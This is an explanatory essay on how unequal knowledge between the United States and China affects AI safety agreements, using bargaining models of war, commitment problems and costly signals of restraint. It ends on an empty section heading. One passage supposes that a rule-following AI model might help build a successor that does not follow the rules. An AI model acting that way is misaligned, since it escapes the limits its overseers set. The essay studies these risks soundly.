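# Unequal knowledge between rivals and cooperation on AI safety

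## What it means for one rival to understand the other better

The United States and China are rivals and the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Each has reason to fear an accident or misuse involving a system the other built, so both could gain from agreements on AI safety, meaning shared practices that keep such systems from doing serious harm. The officials, companies and scientists who would have to make those agreements do not know each other equally well. How much that matters, and whether anything would change it, depends partly on game theory and partly on what people on each side read.

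Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher on China at the Center for the Governance of AI, described the imbalance in the spring of 2019, after a year of translating Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter, ChinAI. He reported that Chinese outlets translated and analysed major Western developments within a day or two, such as a report on the malicious use of AI, a new result from DeepMind or OpenAI, or even an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed the speed to a competitive and fast-growing Chinese science and technology press. MIT Technology Review's summary of his point, which The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* reprinted that April, called this an "asymmetrical understanding". Most Chinese researchers could read English and had nearly all major Western research in translation, but "the reverse is not true".

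Ding also thought that Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI. Some of this came from sensationalism and deliberate exaggeration by interest groups, but a good part came from not knowing what Chinese companies were doing at the technical level. His example was Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. A Chinese-language essay by the investment writer Li Guofei, drawing on interviews with insiders, described customer data scattered among departments that treated it as their own property, and "pitifully few" engineers working only on algorithms. The essay was public, but few people writing about Tencent in English had consulted it. Ding told Fortune (2019) that reports made a similar mistake with patents, noting China's lead in AI patents and papers but omitting that researchers outside China cited the American ones more often. He warned that such errors could lead to misguided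 policy.

This evidence dates from 2019 and needs rechecking before anyone repeats it. In June 2023, Ding's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* still put overestimating Chinese AI first among Western misconceptions, and estimated that Chinese laboratories had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The gap has since narrowed a great deal. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's yearly AI Index, which puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. Both figures can be right, because the first compares scores and the second measures a delay. Calling Chinese AI nearly level with American AI was an exaggeration in 2019 but is roughly right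 in 2026. Some people still overrate Chinese AI. Seth's *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (2026) reports a Pew Research Centre survey in which more than a third of Americans put China ahead, though a public poll is weak evidence about officials or engineers.

What Ding's report said about translation has held up better for China than for the United States. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the risks of advanced AI in January 2026, a popular Chinese account summarised it the next day. But Americans no longer ignore Chinese research, if they ever did. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that American researchers recognise genuine innovation in the Chinese laboratories'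 papers. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that more than 60 papers by US authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, though using them does not require reading Chinese. If Americans still miss some Chinese work, it is probably policy writing and essays like Li's more than technical papers.

### Three things to know about a rival

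Asymmetric understanding means that one rival's beliefs about the other are markedly more accurate than the other's beliefs about it. Only accuracy counts, so a side that reads a great deal about its rival but draws the wrong conclusions has gained nothing by this measure. The asymmetry can exist even when both rivals are badly informed, if one is much worse informed than the other. Any comparison has to specify a subject and a date, because Washington might judge Chinese chips well and Chinese politics badly, and a sound judgement becomes outdated.

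Understanding a rival also depends on who has the knowledge. Ding compared two communities of researchers and journalists, not two governments, and a Chinese engineer's knowledge of the American literature may never reach the officials who negotiate. The American side has a similar problem. Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) describes people around the AI industry who say they have no expertise on China and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do.

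A state can be right or wrong about a rival's capabilities (what it is able to do), its intentions (what it wants and plans to do), and its beliefs about the state itself. Capabilities are usually the easiest to check from outside. Intentions are harder, and people tend to guess them from capabilities. Scobell and He (2026) argue in *The Washington Quarterly* that analysts who look only at capabilities get China "half right" and then extrapolate the most extreme ambitions. Observers can also make the opposite mistake and infer capabilities from intentions. When China's national AI plan made AI a strategic priority in July 2017, Ding recalls, many Western observers assumed that China must already be a leader.

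The intention that matters most for safety is whether China is racing to build AI that surpasses human beings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to do so before the United States. Thompson reports that confidence in this view is weakening. One reason is a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which shows that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, is devoted to building artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches or beats human experts across fields. Liang's goal does not establish the government's, however, and Thompson finds it unclear whether the Chinese government regards AI as the key to geopolitical dominance in the way America does.

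Understanding a rival also means knowing how the rival sees one's own side. American officials may be sure that they would never turn advanced AI against the Chinese state. But according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), if the United States acquired powerful AI well before anyone else, foreign governments might fear that it would use the advantage to undermine their countries' survival, which the paper calls "trampling". American officials who do not know how strongly Beijing holds this fear will misread whatever Beijing does because of it. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a survey of economic models of conflict, says that scholars have studied this kind of uncertainty even less than the others.

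### Reading, knowing and keeping secrets

A rival can have a document and still misunderstand it. ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* relays an example from a professional translator. A Chinese reader who believed that bilingual homes delay children's speech cited an English abstract that reported "limited evidence" for the delay. She took this to mean that some evidence existed, but not much, and Google Translate and ChatGPT translated it the same way. In academic English, the phrase means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Safety evaluations often use phrases like this, so a report of "limited evidence" that a model has a dangerous ability could be mistranslated as a finding that it does.

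Other information is lost because nobody wrote it down or because somebody cut it out. Ding suspected in 2023 that much of the engineering skill behind OpenAI's methods for training models on human feedback was hard to pick up from a paper. AI Frontiers found that Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Its readers therefore missed Amodei's view of their government, which a negotiator would want to know at least as much as Amodei's views on AI.

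A rival can also read widely and still misjudge the other side's motives. In ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Ding introduces a commentary by the *Beijing Cultural Review* that attributes American policy largely to the profit motive of Silicon Valley investors, who it says play up rivalry with China to protect their own interests. Ding finds some of its comparisons too crude, and adds that he has written before about how Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy. So we can't assume that Chinese readers understand more because they see more.

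Private information, in economics, is what one side knows about itself and the other side does not. Some of it is secret, but some has been published and the other side hasn't read it. For most English speakers in 2019, the disorder in Tencent's data was effectively private, although anyone who read Chinese could find Li's essay. Translation makes such writing accessible, but it can't reveal facts that nobody has published.

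Because the sources of knowledge differ so much, each side can be ahead in something at the same moment:

- In published research the advantage has lain with China, whose researchers read English. Patents show a similar tilt: VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* finds that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on American frontier technology, with a weaker flow the other way.
- Government plans are public in both countries, but Chinese analysts seem to follow the American ones more closely. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) opens an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong by tracing a decade of American measures, from the restrictions on the company Huawei to a reported proposal to ban Chinese models. The Western reading of the 2017 Chinese plan was a good deal less careful.
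- With unreleased models the advantage is American. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* mentions Anthropic's decision to withhold its Claude Mythos model from the public as too dangerous. Chinese researchers could not simply try it out, whereas many Chinese models are open-weight, so that anyone can download and test them.
- Leaders' aims are the murkiest case. Chan argued in The Wire China's *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China's Industrial Policy* (2025) that the American retreat in that year's tariff dispute had shown Beijing how much economic pain Washington would bear, while Beijing could keep its own limits vague. That is one analyst's reading, and it concerns trade.

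### Games, types and equilibria

Much of the theory about rivals uses games, which are models where two or more sides each choose an action and each side's payoff depends on all their choices. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use a simple game in which two players each act either dovishly or hawkishly. In AI, this might mean holding back a risky system or pressing on with it. If both are dovish, each gets 1. If both are hawkish, each gets 0. If one is hawkish and the other dovish, the hawk gets *g*, which is less than 1, and the dove gets −*l*, a loss.

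In an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing their choice alone. When both players have the payoffs just described, this game has two equilibria, one where both are dovish and one where both are hawkish. Switching alone lowers a player's payoff from 1 to *g* in the first and from 0 to −*l* in the second. So the same two players can end up in peace or conflict, though both would prefer peace.

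The model then adds a second kind of player, a "bad" one, who always acts hawkishly. Whether a player is normal or bad is called its type. Type is private information because each player knows its own type but can only assign a probability to the rival's. A normal player who thinks the rival is probably bad will act hawkishly to avoid the loss *l*.

The two players can suspect each other to different degrees, which is one simple way to model unequal trust. But the model treats each player's level of suspicion as common knowledge, so neither can be wrong about how much its rival suspects it. The basic game therefore leaves out the fear that *Demonstrating Restraint* describes.

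### A ladder of safety protocols

An AI safety protocol is an agreed practice for reducing AI risk. Protocols vary widely in how much they demand, and one useful way to order them is by how much each side must learn about the other.

Parallel domestic practice is the least demanding form of cooperation. It is a kind of coordination, which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, define as parties pursuing common goals separately, in contrast to collaboration, in which they work jointly. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a rule that each government applies to its own forces. Companies do something similar when they publish safety frameworks, and several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments.

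Bucknall and colleagues rate joint work on evaluations as harder than joint work on written protocols, because even test methods can be sensitive. Two laboratories might share, without the results, a procedure for testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but such tests draw on knowledge that governments guard. The researchers think general testing software, such as the British government's *Inspect*, carries little risk of exposing such knowledge.

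Under an incident warning system, one side would tell the other when something has gone wrong. They would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which incidents are serious enough to report, and who receives the report. Existing public databases draw on news stories, so they miss whatever companies and governments keep quiet. Shared vocabulary is a modest start. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a jointly written glossary, first published in August 2024, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security side by side. Sending a warning is much harder than writing definitions, because it reveals one's own failure to a rival.

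Verified limits are the highest level of cooperation. An example is a cap on the computing power used to train a model, with a way to check that both sides respect it. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn what security the building has. Cold War rivals and their successors found ways around similar problems. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes reaching verified commitments in stages, beginning with chip tracking, secure lines between officials and voluntary disclosure.

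The ladder's order is approximate. For example, Bucknall and colleagues count research on verification methods among the easier things for rivals to do together, although applying those methods to a rival's data centres is the hardest step on the ladder.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for investing in mutual knowledge usually runs like this:

1. Unequal knowledge between rivals hinders agreement on AI safety.
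2. Certain channels, namely translation, monitoring from open sources and scientific exchange, reduce the inequality.
3. Therefore those channels make agreement more feasible.

Neither premise is safe to assume, so each needs its own test. The first can be tested mainly with models of bargaining, conflict and technology races, and the second mainly with evidence about what the channels actually deliver.

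*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models contests in which both sides risk disaster by persisting. It finds that when two sides start out equally informed, a small enough improvement in only one side's information raises the chance of peace. The gain is exactly half of what comes from improving both sides' information, because the sides are interchangeable at the starting point. So a little inequality can be better than equal ignorance if it comes from one side learning more. The result covers only small departures from equality, and the imbalance between the United States and China may be large and long-standing. But it suggests that the total amount of knowledge may matter as much as its distribution. Reducing the imbalance also doesn't always help. For example, the United States could do so by cutting Chinese researchers off from its papers, which would bring neither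 side closer to an agreement.

The second premise is false if a channel mostly helps the side that already knows more, or if it delivers documents that readers misinterpret, as with the "limited evidence" abstract.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that what the rivals learn will make them want a deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the American government learned that its lead was larger than it had thought, it might see less reason to accept limits. A Chinese government that learned this might refuse an agreement that kept it in second place.

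## How private information and weak promises block a bargain

Rivals may fail to agree on AI safety even when an agreement would benefit both. Political scientists have worked longest on a harsher version of this puzzle, the question of why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would have. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the answer that much subsequent work builds on. He accepted that leaders are often irrational and that some start wars whose costs fall on other people, but he set both points aside to ask whether two states could still end up fighting if each acted as a single rational decision-maker. His model concerns war, so each step in applying it to AI requires an inference, and some of those inferences are shaky.

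### Why a deal always exists

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. They can agree to split it in any proportion, or they can fight. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by *cA* and B's by *cB*, in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth *p* − *cA* to A and 1 − *p* − *cB* to B.

A prefers any share larger than *p* − *cA* to fighting. B prefers a deal to fighting if it gets more than 1 − *p* − *cB*, which means A's share must be below *p* + *cB*. So both states do better than they would in a war if A's share is between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB*. This bargaining range has width *cA* + *cB*. A change in A's strength shifts the range up or down, but the range can't vanish as long as *cA* + *cB* is positive.

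In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning, so the fight is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each player at least $31 is better for both. Fearon therefore rejected the common explanation that wars happen because both sides expect to gain, since both players expect to gain from this fight but would gain more by settling. He similarly argued that the lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose to when a better deal is available.

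The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling so much that it would prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half. Third, the prize can be divided. Fearon thought states could get around most apparent exceptions to this by paying each other or trading one issue for another. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

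### What ignorance can and can't explain

People often blame wars on miscalculation, and the $100 game seems to support this. If both players feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both that much.

Fearon didn't think this was enough to explain war. Two sensible people with the same facts should arrive at the same odds, so if their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Both should realise this and treat the other's confidence as a reason to doubt their own. They could then compare what they know, agree on the odds and find a deal. A state unsure whether its rival would fight could also ask. Germany could have asked Britain and Russia in 1914 what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

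Rivals can't learn each other's private information just by asking, because each side wants a good share as well as peace, which gives it a reason to lie. A state may exaggerate its strength or resolve to get better terms. It may also hide its strength so that the enemy can't prepare, or hide its plans so that it doesn't look like the aggressor. Fearon modeled a bargain in which B can make any announcement at no cost before A makes a demand. He proved that the announcement has no effect in equilibria where A doesn't choose its demand at random. If A demanded less after some announcements than after others, B would choose the one that led to the smallest demand, however willing it was to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914, Russian ministers warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already told his ambassador in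 London to expect "some blustering".

A signal is more believable when it carries a burden or risk that a less determined side wouldn't accept. States send such signals by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public threats that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. But the signals that distinguish a determined state from a bluffing one often make war more likely, so a state may have to risk war to prove that it would fight.

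The 1904 war between Japan and Russia, as Fearon describes it, comes close to a pure case of one rival understanding the situation better than the other. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew Russia's weaknesses in the Far East well. It also knew how far its own army had improved, which hardly any European government did. Its chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Russia therefore refused to compromise through a year of proposals. Japan would have preferred a deal but couldn't use its superior knowledge to get one, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

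By analogy, a laboratory that had privately overtaken a rival abroad could face the same problem. Rivals would take its announcement for marketing, and proving the claim would mean revealing methods it wants to keep secret. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which rivals can test for themselves.

Fearon himself doubted that secrets explain most misjudgements of strength. If they did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude from an enemy's refusal to back down that it is stronger than they thought. He knew of no clear instance of this, although leaders often revise their view of how much an enemy cares about the dispute. Many wrong estimates of power may come from people reasoning badly about the same facts, and better information would do less to correct those errors.

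### A secret about cost

A small example shows how a sensible state can choose to risk a breakdown. States A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Both know that A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war and that fighting would cost A 0.1. Fighting would cost B either 0.3 or 0.1. B knows which, but A knows only that the probability of the higher cost is 0.7. War is therefore worth 0.4 to A, 0.2 to a high-cost B and 0.4 to a low-cost B.

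Say that A makes a single proposal and that B's refusal means war. A low-cost B accepts if it keeps at least 0.4, so A can safely ask for 0.6. A high-cost B would settle for 0.2, so A could also ask for 0.8 and hope. That demand earns A, on average:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

This beats the safe 0.6, so A asks for 0.8 and accepts a 30% chance of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, works through a similar case and points out that if war follows, A has not made a mistake, because it knowingly took the risk to get better terms. A low-cost B would like to reveal its cost, but A can't rely on the claim, because a high-cost B would say the same to double its share from 0.2 to 0.4.

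Now suppose B makes the proposal. B knows that war is worth 0.4 to A, so it offers A 0.4 and keeps 0.6. A accepts because fighting would earn it no more, though B could offer slightly more to make sure. Both types of B make this offer, so bargaining doesn't break down. A doesn't need to know B's cost, because it can compare the offer with what it expects to get from war.

So the same ignorance produces either a 30% chance of war or none, depending on which side makes the proposal. If this carries over to AI, which is an inference, a take-it-or-leave-it proposal is safer when it comes from the side that understands the other better. Where Chinese officials know American constraints well but American officials know Chinese ones poorly, that would favour a Chinese draft. However, real negotiators usually exchange many drafts, and neither government has the power to make one final offer.

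Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, avoided this dependence on the order of moves by using a method from economics that covers every possible bargaining procedure in which either side can always reject a deal and fight. They found that when the only private information is about the costs of war, some procedure always exists that keeps the peace. For example, a mediator can propose a split that matches the odds of victory. In the case above, each side would get 0.5, which is more than A or either type of B could expect from war.

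A procedure that always avoids war must give every type of B the same terms on average, because if a determined B got more, every B would act determined. A state can therefore profit from greater resolve only where there is some risk of war. The mediator is also hard to introduce, because A expects 0.68 from its gamble and would get 0.5 from the mediator. If A has the power to make the demand, it would rather keep that power.

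If A learned B's cost exactly, it would ask a high-cost B for 0.8 and a low-cost B for 0.6, and war would never happen. Partial information, however, can make war more likely. A gambles on asking for 0.8 only if it thinks the high cost is more likely than not. Suppose it starts by giving the high cost a probability of 0.4, so it plays safe and there is no war. An intelligence report then moves its estimate to 0.7 or 0.1, with equal chances. If the estimate rises to 0.7, A asks for 0.8 and faces a 30% chance of war. If it falls to 0.1, A still plays safe. Averaged over both possible reports, the risk of war has risen from zero to 15%.

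In this case, a high-cost B has reason to hide its cost. It kept 0.4 when A played safe, but a well-informed A would leave it only 0.2. If the same holds in AI, a government that finds a long race hard to afford has a motive to hide that, even when it wants a deal.

### A secret about strength

B's cost of war affects A only by changing what B will accept. B's strength also affects what A would get from a war, which makes bargaining harder even when B makes the offer.

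Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and both sides know this. A's chance of winning is 0.4 if B is strong and 0.7 if B is weak, but only B knows whether it is strong or weak. A's expected payoff from war is 0.3 against a strong B and 0.6 against a weak one. B's expected payoff is 0.5 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak.

If A knew B's type, a strong B would offer A 0.3 and a weak B would offer 0.6, and A would accept either. But if A always accepted 0.3 without knowing B's type, a weak B would offer 0.3 too and keep 0.7 instead of 0.4. So A has to refuse the low offer often enough to make bluffing pointless. Suppose that A accepts it with probability *a*. A weak B that bluffs keeps 0.7 if A accepts and gets 0.2 from war if A refuses. Honesty is at least as good when:

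0.7*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) ≤ 0.4

This simplifies to *a* ≤ 0.4. In the resulting equilibrium, a weak B offers 0.6 and A always accepts, while a strong B offers 0.3 and A accepts only 40% of the time. A is willing to refuse the strong B's offer because war with a strong B is also worth 0.3 to A. The strong B earns 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58, which is better than the 0.5 it gets from war or the 0.4 it would keep by offering 0.6. If it made an offer between 0.3 and 0.6, A would assume it was bluffing and refuse.

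Economists call this a separating equilibrium because each type makes a different offer and so reveals itself. The types would still separate if A refused the low offer more often, so accepting it 40% of the time gives the lowest chance of war of any such equilibrium. Even then, a strong B that tells the truth ends up at war 60% of the time. If the two types are equally likely, the overall chance of war is 30%.

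If the two types are equally likely, there is also a pooling equilibrium, in which both make the same offer. A's expected value for war is then 0.45, the average of 0.3 and 0.6. Both types of B offer A 0.45, A accepts, and B keeps 0.55, which is more than war would bring either a strong B (0.5) or a weak B (0.2). If A treats any lower offer as a sign of weakness and refuses it, neither type gains by changing its offer. War never happens, and A never learns which type it faced.

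The basic theory doesn't determine which equilibrium two real states would reach, but one argument favours separation. If everyone expects B to offer 0.45 and B offers 0.3 instead, a strong B gains if A accepts more than a quarter of the time, but a weak B gains only if A accepts more than 70% of the time. A might reasonably infer that only a strong B would make the lower offer, and then the pooled deal breaks down. The weak B's payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.4, while the strong B's rises slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58. The peaceful outcome is therefore fragile, because a strong B has a reason to break it.

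The pooled deal also requires war to be costly enough. Fey and Ramsay give a test for cases where only one side has private information about strength, and they apply it to an earlier bargaining model by Reed. If the two sides' combined costs are less than the difference between A's average chance of winning and its chance against the strongest possible B, no procedure can guarantee peace. Here those chances are 0.55 and 0.4, a difference of 0.15. The combined costs are 0.2, so a peaceful deal is possible. If each side's cost were 0.05, it wouldn't be, because a strong B would insist on 0.55 and A would insist on an average of 0.5, which add up to more than the 1 available to share.

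The outcome still depends on who proposes. If A makes the only proposal, it can ask for 0.5, which both types of B accept, or for 0.8, which only a weak B accepts. Asking for 0.8 gives A an expected 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so A takes the risk. The chance of war is then 50%, which is worse than in either equilibrium when B proposes.

Both kinds of secret have rough counterparts in AI, though the mapping is an inference. The harm a slowdown would do to a country's economy is mostly a secret about cost. The quality of its unreleased models is a secret about strength, because it determines how the other side would fare if talks failed and both kept racing. If the mapping is right, secrets about unreleased models are more dangerous, and the United States currently has more of them. Chinese officials may know American politics and research very well and still be in A's position regarding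 what American laboratories are holding back.

### Deals that fail with nothing hidden

Even when two sides know everything about each other, a deal can fail because one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can stop them. This is a commitment problem, which Fearon treated as a separate cause of war.

One version of the commitment problem comes from the advantage of striking first. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, so a truce that both want may not last. In the model, the range of deals that can hold without an enforcer shrinks as the first-strike advantage grows. Fearon doubted that this often causes war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely that a large first-strike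 advantage makes other problems harder to solve.

A change in power over time matters more often. In Slantchev's example, A and B are dividing territory worth $10 billion now and another $10 billion in ten years. A war would cost each of them $1 billion. A would win today with probability 0.75, but B is growing, and in ten years A's chance will be 0.25. Both know all of this. In ten years B could get $6.5 billion by fighting, so A can expect to keep at most $3.5 billion then. Even if B gives A the whole $10 billion today, A's total under peace is at most $13.5 billion. A attacks now because a victory would bring it the territory for both periods, which makes its expected gain from war 0.75 × 20 − 1 = $14 billion.

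B would gladly promise to make modest demands in ten years, but once it is strong, it will have no reason to keep the promise. Whether A attacks depends on the size of the shift. If A's chance were going to fall only to 0.35, peace would be worth $14.5 billion to A and it wouldn't attack. Fearon observed that the declining state in this situation fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack.

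This mechanism doesn't depend on ignorance, so more knowledge won't remove it and may bring war sooner. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) illustrates this with Britain in the 1930s. The British government made its concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims. As it learned more, it became convinced that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. If uncertainty had been the main problem, learning what he wanted should have made Britain more willing to settle.

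Powell also argues that disputes over things nobody can divide are really commitment problems. Two states could settle such a dispute by a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the destruction of fighting, but the loser could still go to war instead of accepting the result.

A rising state can sometimes remove the problem of weak promises by limiting its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states don't do this more often, given that some have created demilitarised zones or abandoned weapons programmes for this reason. If the analogy holds, a verified cap on computing power for AI training would work similarly. It would limit how powerful the leader could become, so the rival wouldn't have to trust the leader's promise about how it would use its power.

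### How a leader could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, applies this reasoning to AI, examining how the United States could ease other governments' fear of "trampling". That fear would be greatest if an American lead in AI seemed likely to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way indefinitely across every form of power. Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible, but a government that feared it enough might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war.

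They see two obstacles that ordinary diplomacy doesn't face to the same degree. The *power-shift problem* is that a promise has to hold even after the country that made it has become vastly more powerful. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI, and a country that no longer needs other states has little reason to care about its reputation with them. The *type-shift problem* is that the people in charge may change, or change their minds. In standard models, a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way, but a rival may doubt that a restrained state would stay restrained once it had so much power.

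Costly signals come in four kinds, in a classification that Patell and Guest take from the political scientist Quek:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Effect of good behaviour on the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids it | A public promise that would damage the government if it broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | The expense of building a base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | The upkeep of that base |
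| Reducible cost | Now | Recovers some or all of it | Assets that a third party returns if the sender keeps its word |

Quek's examples of the base concern a state that wants to prove it would fight. Sunk costs do not help a state prove restraint. In Patell and Guest's model, a preventive war costs each side *c*. If there is no war, a restrained leader gains nothing from exploiting its advantage, while an aggressive leader gains a large amount, *V_D*. Suppose a restrained leader can avoid the war by spending *m* up front to convince its rival of its good intentions. It will do this only if *m* is less than *c*. An aggressive leader can spend the same amount, avoid the same war and then collect *V_D*. It has more reason to spend *m* than the restrained leader has, so spending it does not prove good intentions. Instalment costs fail in the same way.

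Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they depend on what the leader does later. If breaking the promise costs at least *V_D*, even an aggressive leader will keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces. Making the cost that large is difficult. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country profits. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that the prospect of reputational damage can make assurances credible. But a survey about ordinary disputes is weak evidence about a country that no longer needs the international system.

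Their more tangible idea is escrow, in which the United States would house a large number of AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike money, the chips could stay there indefinitely and still be useful, so the threat of losing them would not expire. The United States might still take the chips back by force, but it would have to act against the host and the rival at the same time. No government has tried anything like this, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to it today.

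A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making the threatening act impossible. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overwhelm another country, or that refuse anyone's request to help do so. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would also need to confirm that no secret system existed elsewhere, which could require intrusive monitoring. Harmless-looking research might still lead to weapons, and a model that followed the rules might help build a successor that didn't. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining weaker measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave and requiring Congress to be consulted before a first strike. Some of these could backfire. For example, announcing new rules for AI-derived weapons may suggest that the weapons are close.

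They are most hopeful when the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Their model of changing types gives a way to estimate how much this doubt helps. If the rival would lose *V_B* by being overwhelmed and *c* by fighting a preventive war, it holds off as long as the chance of being overwhelmed is at most *c*/*V_B*. Suppose that being overwhelmed is ten times as bad as a preventive war, so the rival tolerates a risk of up to 10%. If it gives the three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall risk is 9% and it doesn't attack. If it becomes certain of the first two, the risk rises to 30% and it attacks. The probabilities are invented, but in general the rival sees a greater risk as it learns that the first two possibilities are more likely,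 even if the American government's intentions haven't changed.

A rival that learns only about capabilities may therefore become harder to reassure, and information about intentions is much more difficult to supply. Uncertainty may also discourage an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The essay treats this as a flaw in proposals to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, but it is an advantage for a country that wants time to demonstrate restraint.

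### When the prize isn't a pie

One objection to using Fearon's model for AI is that rivals racing for a decisive technology aren't dividing anything. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If that expectation is right, the prize is close to all-or-nothing. Also, if talks fail, the two countries carry on building AI, which is profitable, and don't necessarily go to war.

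This seriously weakens the claim that a deal always exists. The bargaining range has width *cA* + *cB*, so the sum of the two costs must be positive. War meets that condition because it destroys things, but racing may not, at least in the racers' view. If A believes that racing brings it extra growth worth 0.2 beyond its chance of winning, its cost is −0.2. If B's cost is 0.1, A demands at least *p* + 0.2 and B will concede at most *p* + 0.1, so no deal is possible, however well they understand each other.

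The bargaining range reopens if both sides come to see the race itself as dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a game of the AI race and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. If Fearon's logic applies, a country that persuades its rival that racing is dangerous makes the rival more willing to settle. But the country that is behind has the most to gain from persuading the leader to slow down, so it has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, and the leader has reason to suspect its warnings. Evidence that the leader can check for itself would therefore be more persuasive than argument.

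The commitment problem also remains, and a fast race makes it worse. In Fearon's account, preventive war requires a shift in power that is large compared with the cost of fighting, and a decisive technology would cause about the largest shift imaginable. Two countries could in principle agree to share the benefits of whatever the winner built, but the winner could then ignore the agreement, much as the loser of Powell's lottery could still go to war.

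How well the model fits also depends on what the countries are negotiating. A limit on computing power affects who gets ahead, so it raises most of the problems that a territorial settlement does. Warning each other about incidents barely changes the balance of power and leaves little to bargain over, although a government may still prefer to hide its own failures. Some safety protocols could therefore work between rivals that can't trust each other's larger promises.

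The size of the advantage can also change. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In Patell and Guest's terms, a country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would lose less by coming second, so it could tolerate a greater risk that the leader would turn aggressive. If coming second were four times as bad as a preventive war instead of ten times, the tolerable risk would rise from 10% to 25%. This inference rests on a very simple model, but it suggests that the weaker side's defences may help an agreement as much as the stronger side's promises.

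## Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

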